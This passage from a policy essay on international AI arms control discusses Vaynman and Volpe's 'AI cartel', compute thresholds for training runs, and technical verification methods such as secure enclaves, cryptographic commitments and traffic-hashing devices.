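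The likely explanation is that observers could tell a bomber from an airliner but not a bomber factory from an airliner factory. Speed of conversion is one of the four factors that determine distinguishability, and in the 1930s it probably deserved more weight. A single score for "aircraft" does not distinguish limits on a finished weapon from limits on the capacity to build it, a distinction that also matters for AI.

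### Why AI falls in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe end their 2023 article by predicting that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems may run on nearly the same software, so telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. Because so many weapons and products will use AI, that access could expose far more than the system under inspection. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict what others do with AI than what they possess, though a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

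They develop the argument in "Competition and Collusion", their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned its papers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work.

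"Better Monitoring and Better Spying" rejects proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. An inspector who sees a leading AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn about much of a country's army and economy, while one who sees a reactor learns mainly about nuclear technology.

Vaynman and Volpe also think AI will make other weapons harder to distinguish from civilian technology. Fighters in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and retraining an AI system for a new task could make such conversions even faster. A ship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so a disguised warship could look more like a cargo vessel.

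Their dataset excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and engines, and the chapter puts AI in this group. The evidence from 29 episodes is therefore about weapons, and applying it to AI requires an analogy. The prediction may still be right, but "insurmountable" is a strong word for a claim that rests on an analogy.

### An AI cartel

States' choices can sometimes make a technology's military and civilian uses easier to tell apart. Cold War governments put missiles in silos to protect them, which incidentally separated the missiles from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to do something similar on purpose, through what they call an "AI cartel".

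Members of the cartel would agree on features that mark an AI system as military. These could include a cryptographic watermark, special chips, development on isolated networks, or a requirement that people can follow the system's reasoning. Audits would check for these features. Members would also make these standards a condition for selling military AI to other countries, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group attach conditions to their nuclear exports. The cartel would aim to keep military AI visible enough that deception becomes harder and later agreements remain possible, but it wouldn't set any caps itself.

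Most leading AI developers are private companies, so the chapter asks why they would join. It gives three commercial reasons, each with a precedent:

- **Buyers may pay more for certified products.** Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at a premium, and some large retailers insist on it. Governments could likewise buy only AI that met the cartel's standards.
- **Staying out may cost more than joining.** American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets.
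- **Governments can pay for part of the work.** Customs agencies enforce the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, and no company could do that alone.

These are plausible reasons for a company to accept a standard its government wants, but they are weaker when the government itself wants to cheat. The same government that was supposed to refuse unmarked systems would then be buying a secret military one, and it could pay very well.

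A watermark can show that a marked system is military. Its more basic weakness is that it can't show that an unmarked system is civilian, because a cheater would leave the mark out. To catch the cheater, auditors would have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which is the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe say states won't accept.

A footnote in the chapter lists three conditions under which a cartel could work. Being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its rivals, disguising weapons must not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not reveal company information that would weaken the participants. The last condition assumes that much of the problem is already solved. The first is a prediction about how AI will develop, and the states with the most to gain from secrecy are the least likely to rely on it.

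The cartel looks much more useful for weapons that already differ from civilian products, such as cruise missiles, than for general-purpose models. It might stop AI from making those weapons harder to distinguish from civilian products.

### Limiting compute instead

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies distinguishability and integration to AI and concludes that arms control for "AI in general" is unlikely to succeed. An agreement could cover something narrower, though. The usual candidate is *compute*, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. The argument goes like this:

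1. Governments can't yet ban dangerous AI directly, because people understand the dangers too poorly to write the rule. An agreement therefore needs a substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses large training runs, the computations that create the most capable models.
2. Large runs need conspicuous equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines "large-scale" as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Those chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
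3. If the limit applies to every run above a certain size, inspectors don't need to know whether a run is military or civilian.
4. Inspectors can ignore computers that are too small to matter, so most people and companies never meet them.

If all four premises hold, low distinguishability stops being an obstacle, and large training runs leave the dead zone.

The third premise has an interwar parallel. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, both civilian and military. Nobody would then have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but the powers would also have had to give up tractors, lorries and cars. A strict limit on compute similarly stops civilian models that nobody considers a weapon.

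Whether the second premise holds depends on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, including four that would prohibit training runs above a specific number of calculations, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do very roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second. At that rate, $10^{24}$ calculations would take 1,000 chips about a month, and $10^{27}$ would take 100,000 chips more than nine months. The smaller run would be much easier to hide than the larger one, which would be a huge industrial project.

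The strictest proposal also regulates runs above $10^{22}$ calculations and hardware equivalent to 16 H100 chips, which would fit in two servers. Sixteen chips could reach $10^{22}$ calculations in under three weeks. Equipment on that scale is no longer conspicuous, so the argument that relies on visible buildings fails.

### Visible buildings, hidden work

Outsiders can find even a very large data centre without knowing what happens inside, as with the nuclear plants of 1967. Daley points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below the limit may need to see how the operator connects the chips and what it runs on them. That could reveal which sites support national security and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

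Compute limits therefore address distinguishability but do little about integration. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers low distinguishability and high integration, the same combination as the dead zone, though only as a quick illustration. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that nuclear inspectors could check compliance without seeing much valuable research, but AI inspectors may not be able to. The next section discusses whether technical tools can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets.

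Governments could avoid some of this by limiting hardware instead of its use. Two of the four proposals with numerical limits also cap processing speed, at very roughly the equivalent of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. If such a cap applied to installed chips, it would work more like the naval treaties, because a data centre's size and power supply give some indication of how many chips it could hold. But it would restrict civilian projects much more than a limit on use would. It could forbid projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure partnership that President Trump announced in January 2025, whatever the owners planned to do with the hardware.

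The other reply, which concerns the first premise, is that compute is only a substitute for what people worry about, and the relationship between the two changes. Daley calls it "not a permanent proxy". Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a training run that obeys the limit may eventually produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities without new training by using more computation to answer a question.

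As training becomes more efficient, negotiators could lower the limit on compute, but each reduction would cover smaller and less visible clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checking small-scale use could mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. A limit that starts well outside the dead zone may therefore drift towards it. This seems to me a reason to treat such a limit as temporary rather than dismiss it.

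### Rejecting arms control for AI altogether

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject limits on compute as well. Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the paper in July, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

They call AI arms control a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change in anything an inspector could count. They say that states compete over hours of chip time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which is suitable for inspection or ceilings. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American law holds American companies to it. A note at the end discloses that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the verification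 argument, after a conversation with one of the authors.

Large collections of chips are physical objects that are hard to hide, though Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can count hours of chip time from outside a building. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes a state that will arm if it can get away with it, so expecting China to cheat doesn't settle the matter, which depends on whether the other side would catch the cheating in time.

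Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled people. This has an advantage over a treaty because it doesn't require China's consent or let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Vaynman and Volpe doubt it can work, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite export controls. Dodge and Hochberg think stricter enforcement could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years.

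Their examples show how difficult that enforcement is. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. To stop such access, the United States would have to know where advanced chips are and who is using them, including, as Dodge and Hochberg say, chips "already in the wild". A treaty on compute would require much of the same information.

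## Verifying an AI agreement without exposing secrets

In August 2026 Daley described a hypothetical agreement that shows how hard the problem is. The United States and China would have to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and allow it to be monitored. If they did so, they could train whatever they liked, with no cap on computation.

AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both states would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the figures didn't match.

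Daley assumes that both states want a monitoring agreement. They might, if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a warning makes surprises less damaging. But a state that expects its lead to be decisive has no reason to sign, however good the monitoring is.

### What an inspector would learn

In the half of the agreement where the United States checks China, American inspectors have to confirm that declared runs were what China said they were, and that China isn't doing undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. Most of the entries below come from Daley, though he does not pair them this way.

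| What inspectors ask for | Why they need it | What else they could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and location of chips | To work out how much computation a site can do | How quickly China could mobilise computing power, and where |
| How the chips are connected | To see whether they could work together on one large run | Where the bottlenecks are |
| How busy the chips are | To see whether declared work accounts for their time | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how often its equipment fails |
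| Network traffic | To see whether several sites are sharing a run | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| The training run itself | To count the computation | How a leading laboratory builds its models |

Inspectors don't need to account for every calculation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, the other side confirms enough of the record, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

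Suppose the threshold is $10^{26}$ calculations and a site has 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a run that size would take the whole site about nine and a half months. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing nine-tenths of the time, a run confined to the remaining tenth would take almost eight years to reach the threshold. But ten such sites could together reach it in nine and a half months using only their unexplained time. A state with more sites therefore has to explain a larger share of each site's work.

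### Replacing the inspector with a program

An inspector who has seen a secret can't prove that she has forgotten it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that software is better in this respect because both sides can read every byte of a program beforehand and make sure that it keeps and sends only what the check requires.

The most mature version is *confidential computing*. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data inside. For Daley's agreement, it could work like this:

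1. American and Chinese engineers agree on a program that reads the records of a training run, adds up the computation and reports only whether the total matches the declaration.
2. The processor signs a description of the software loaded on it, using a key built into the hardware. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the agreed program is running. This step is called attestation.
3. China sends the records into the enclave in encrypted form.
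4. The program runs, the United States receives the answer, and the enclave erases the records.

This would give China demonstrable control over information, much as the INF sensor did for missile factories. However, it only checks the records China puts in, so it can't show that China has no other runs.

### Two demonstrations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested confidential computing in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* how an enclave could run Anthropic's model on the institute's test questions without either organisation giving its material to the other.

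A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and the data. Both organisations reviewed the code and signed it. The real model and data then went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and only the researcher received the results. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes. The transfers and the computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest working out what to approve.

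The pilot used public stand-ins for the real model and data. The model was GPT-2, which is small and old, and the data was five rows from a biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's architecture throughout. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a private computation and carry it out, but with no valuable secret at risk. It also tested a model's answers, whereas Daley's agreement requires counting the computation used in training.

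A second demonstration, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August, used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, explains that an enclave doesn't provide this two-way secrecy by itself, so the team had to build a procedure on top of it.

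This is a much better test, though still one between cooperating parties. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep their prompts hidden from Google. In the 2024 pilot, Nvidia and Microsoft provided the attestation, and China would be unlikely to accept two American companies' assurance that an American chip was keeping its secrets.

Harack thinks organisations could already use the 2024 approach at scale for commercial models. But he doesn't think it is safe to assume it would protect state secrets, because its designers were not trying to keep out the United States or China.

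### Commitments and a shared data centre

Harack's proposed solution relies less on the chips that do the original work. It uses *cryptographic commitments*, which fix what a record contains without revealing it. A common method is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. Someone who has only the hash can't feasibly work out the contents of a complex record.

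While a Chinese data centre is running, equipment computes hashes of its records and sends them to the United States. China keeps the records. Later, the United States picks some of the hashes, and China has to bring the corresponding records to a secure data centre that both states oversee. If China has changed a record, its hash will no longer match the one sent earlier. If the hashes match, an agreed program checks the record, perhaps by repeating part of the computation, and releases only the result of the check.

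The United States can choose the records at random, so it doesn't have to check them all. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and it checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records.

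This could greatly weaken the transparency–security trade-off. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better detection usually means letting inspectors learn more. Here, the United States can raise its chance of detection by checking more records, while the shared data centre still releases only verdicts. In the worked example with no leakage, a 0.78 chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If one record in a thousand is false, about 1,500 checks would give that chance. The formula does not cover work that never entered the records.

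A check can also fail when nobody has cheated. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that faulty software or a stray cosmic ray can stop a hash from matching, just as cheating can. The agreement won't last long if the United States treats every fault as a violation, but the checks won't deter China if it can pass off all its cheating as faults. The two sides would have to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate anything unusual.

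In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic: developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. But they expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

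### Which methods reveal least

Verifying commitments requires equipment that records what AI chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

| Layer | Source of evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Records that the chips make of their own work | Thoroughly vetted designs, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design |
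| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps, small trusted clusters, and software to show that the traffic came only from declared work |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements, combined with repeating some of the declared work | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and better ways to detect faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Little new technology, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
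| Interviews | Answers from staff | Little new technology, but success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | No new agreement, but success is uncertain |

Power readings probably reveal the least, since they contain no code or data. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation.

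Of the methods that could show more, network taps seem to expose the fewest secrets, provided that only hashes leave the site. Security features in chips might expose just as few and could eventually give the most precise results, but China would have to trust the chip. Staff programmes could start soonest, but they offer much weaker control over information because China can't check what a whistleblower left out of a report. Espionage offers China no control, though it would go on even without an agreement.

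The report found a plausible way to tackle each problem it identified in the six layers. But it warned that states could probably get around the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes whatever goes in or out, and the inspecting state receives only the hashes. The operator has to store the original data in case the inspectors ask for it to be checked.

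The most useful part of the design is an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre and gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors. China, as the operator, could recompute each hash and confirm that the signal contained nothing else. Neither state would have to trust a processor made by the other.

In Iraq, American technicians reportedly hid antennas in equipment that was supposed to transmit UNSCOM's pictures. A splitter would have shown the Iraqis what was going down the cable, but not what the antennas were picking up. So Cankaya wants both sides to inspect the equipment and physically monitor the building. His plan includes guards, random inspections and a record of everyone who enters. Inspectors wouldn't see the code, but their visits could still reveal something about the people who work at the site and how it runs.

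The device is also limited as a warning system. It makes it hard to get the results of an undeclared training run out of the building unnoticed, but it does not directly detect the run. This difficulty may deter a cheater, since a model that nobody outside can use is worth much less. But Daley's agreement is supposed to provide warning before a run starts, and he says that a system which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Taps between the chips could record the training itself, and Cankaya and colleagues are working on those separately.

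*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related check, in which inspectors pick an output at random and the operator has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would probably have produced it. The better permitted work predicts the outputs, the less other information they can carry.

Neither design has been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

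### Harmless answers add up

Daley accepts that such tools could help but holds them to a demanding standard he calls *filterability*. It must be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks it is still conjecture that monitoring of large AI clusters could meet this standard against a hostile state.

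One reason is that even a correct, narrow answer can reveal secrets. Suppose the secretariat reports each week whether each of China's 50 largest data centres is doing a declared run. That makes 2,600 yes-or-no answers a year. Together they show which sites do the training, how long the runs last and how often a laboratory starts a new one. An American analyst could use AI to compare these answers with data on hiring, publications and chip deliveries, and might work out when the next major model was due.

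A filter can't remove all of this, because some of it is the warning the agreement exists to provide, but it can limit what else is revealed. Daley wants technicians to test how much a system leaks when someone asks it many questions and combines the answers with other data. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think success on separate tasks shows that a whole monitoring system would be safe against a state.

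### How much checking is enough

Daley fears that these problems will make each other worse. If China restricts access because it worries about spying, the United States becomes less sure that China is complying, and opponents of the agreement in Washington demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which makes China worry more about spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle by extracting more information from whatever China hands over.

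The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year shows why better instruments may not settle disagreements about verification. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so there was a clear reason for some inspections, but the number depended on how much risk of cheating and espionage each government would tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five might not have produced a complete ban.

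Both sides in the argument over muffling a nuclear test in a cavity made technical claims. Opponents of a ban assumed favourable geology and successful construction, while supporters stressed the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences for a cheater if it failed.

Daley's agreement would raise the same kind of dispute. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. If one record in a thousand is false, raising the chance of catching at least one from 96% to 99% takes about 4,600 random checks instead of 3,200. The sampling formula gives these numbers, but governments would still have to decide whether 96% is good enough.

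In 1963, though, four more inspections would have meant four more groups of foreigners travelling around the Soviet Union, whereas 1,400 more checks would use computing time and reveal very little if the shared data centre works as intended. The United States could ask for more certainty without asking for many more secrets, which would interrupt Daley's loop. This is the best reason to share Harack's optimism, and Daley gives it too little weight.

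But the benefit applies only to records. If American critics say that China may have a hidden data centre, checking more records from known ones won't show whether it does. The United States would have to rely on intelligence, track chips through the supply chain, or ask to visit more places, which could easily restart Daley's loop.

### Commercial and secret work in the same building

Harack and Daley disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Harack expects confidential computing to work for commercial models but doubts that it can protect state secrets. Daley's agreement could require it to protect both, because the same cluster may train a chatbot one month and analyse intelligence the next. If China exempts its military computing, it can hide a training run there, but including that computing would require the system to protect state secrets.

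Separating secret work from commercial work would help. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. China could put its most secret work in clusters below the threshold and let the agreement cover the large commercial ones. This becomes less practical if military AI needs large training runs of its own, or if small clusters can easily work together.

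Demonstrations so far have involved organisations that wanted each other to succeed. In a more informative trial, American and Chinese specialists would attack the same device, one team trying to extract secrets and the other trying to conceal work. Daley suggests starting joint tests before governments settle their negotiating positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, so he proposes much shorter rounds of testing for AI, which national agencies or unofficial groups could begin without a treaty.
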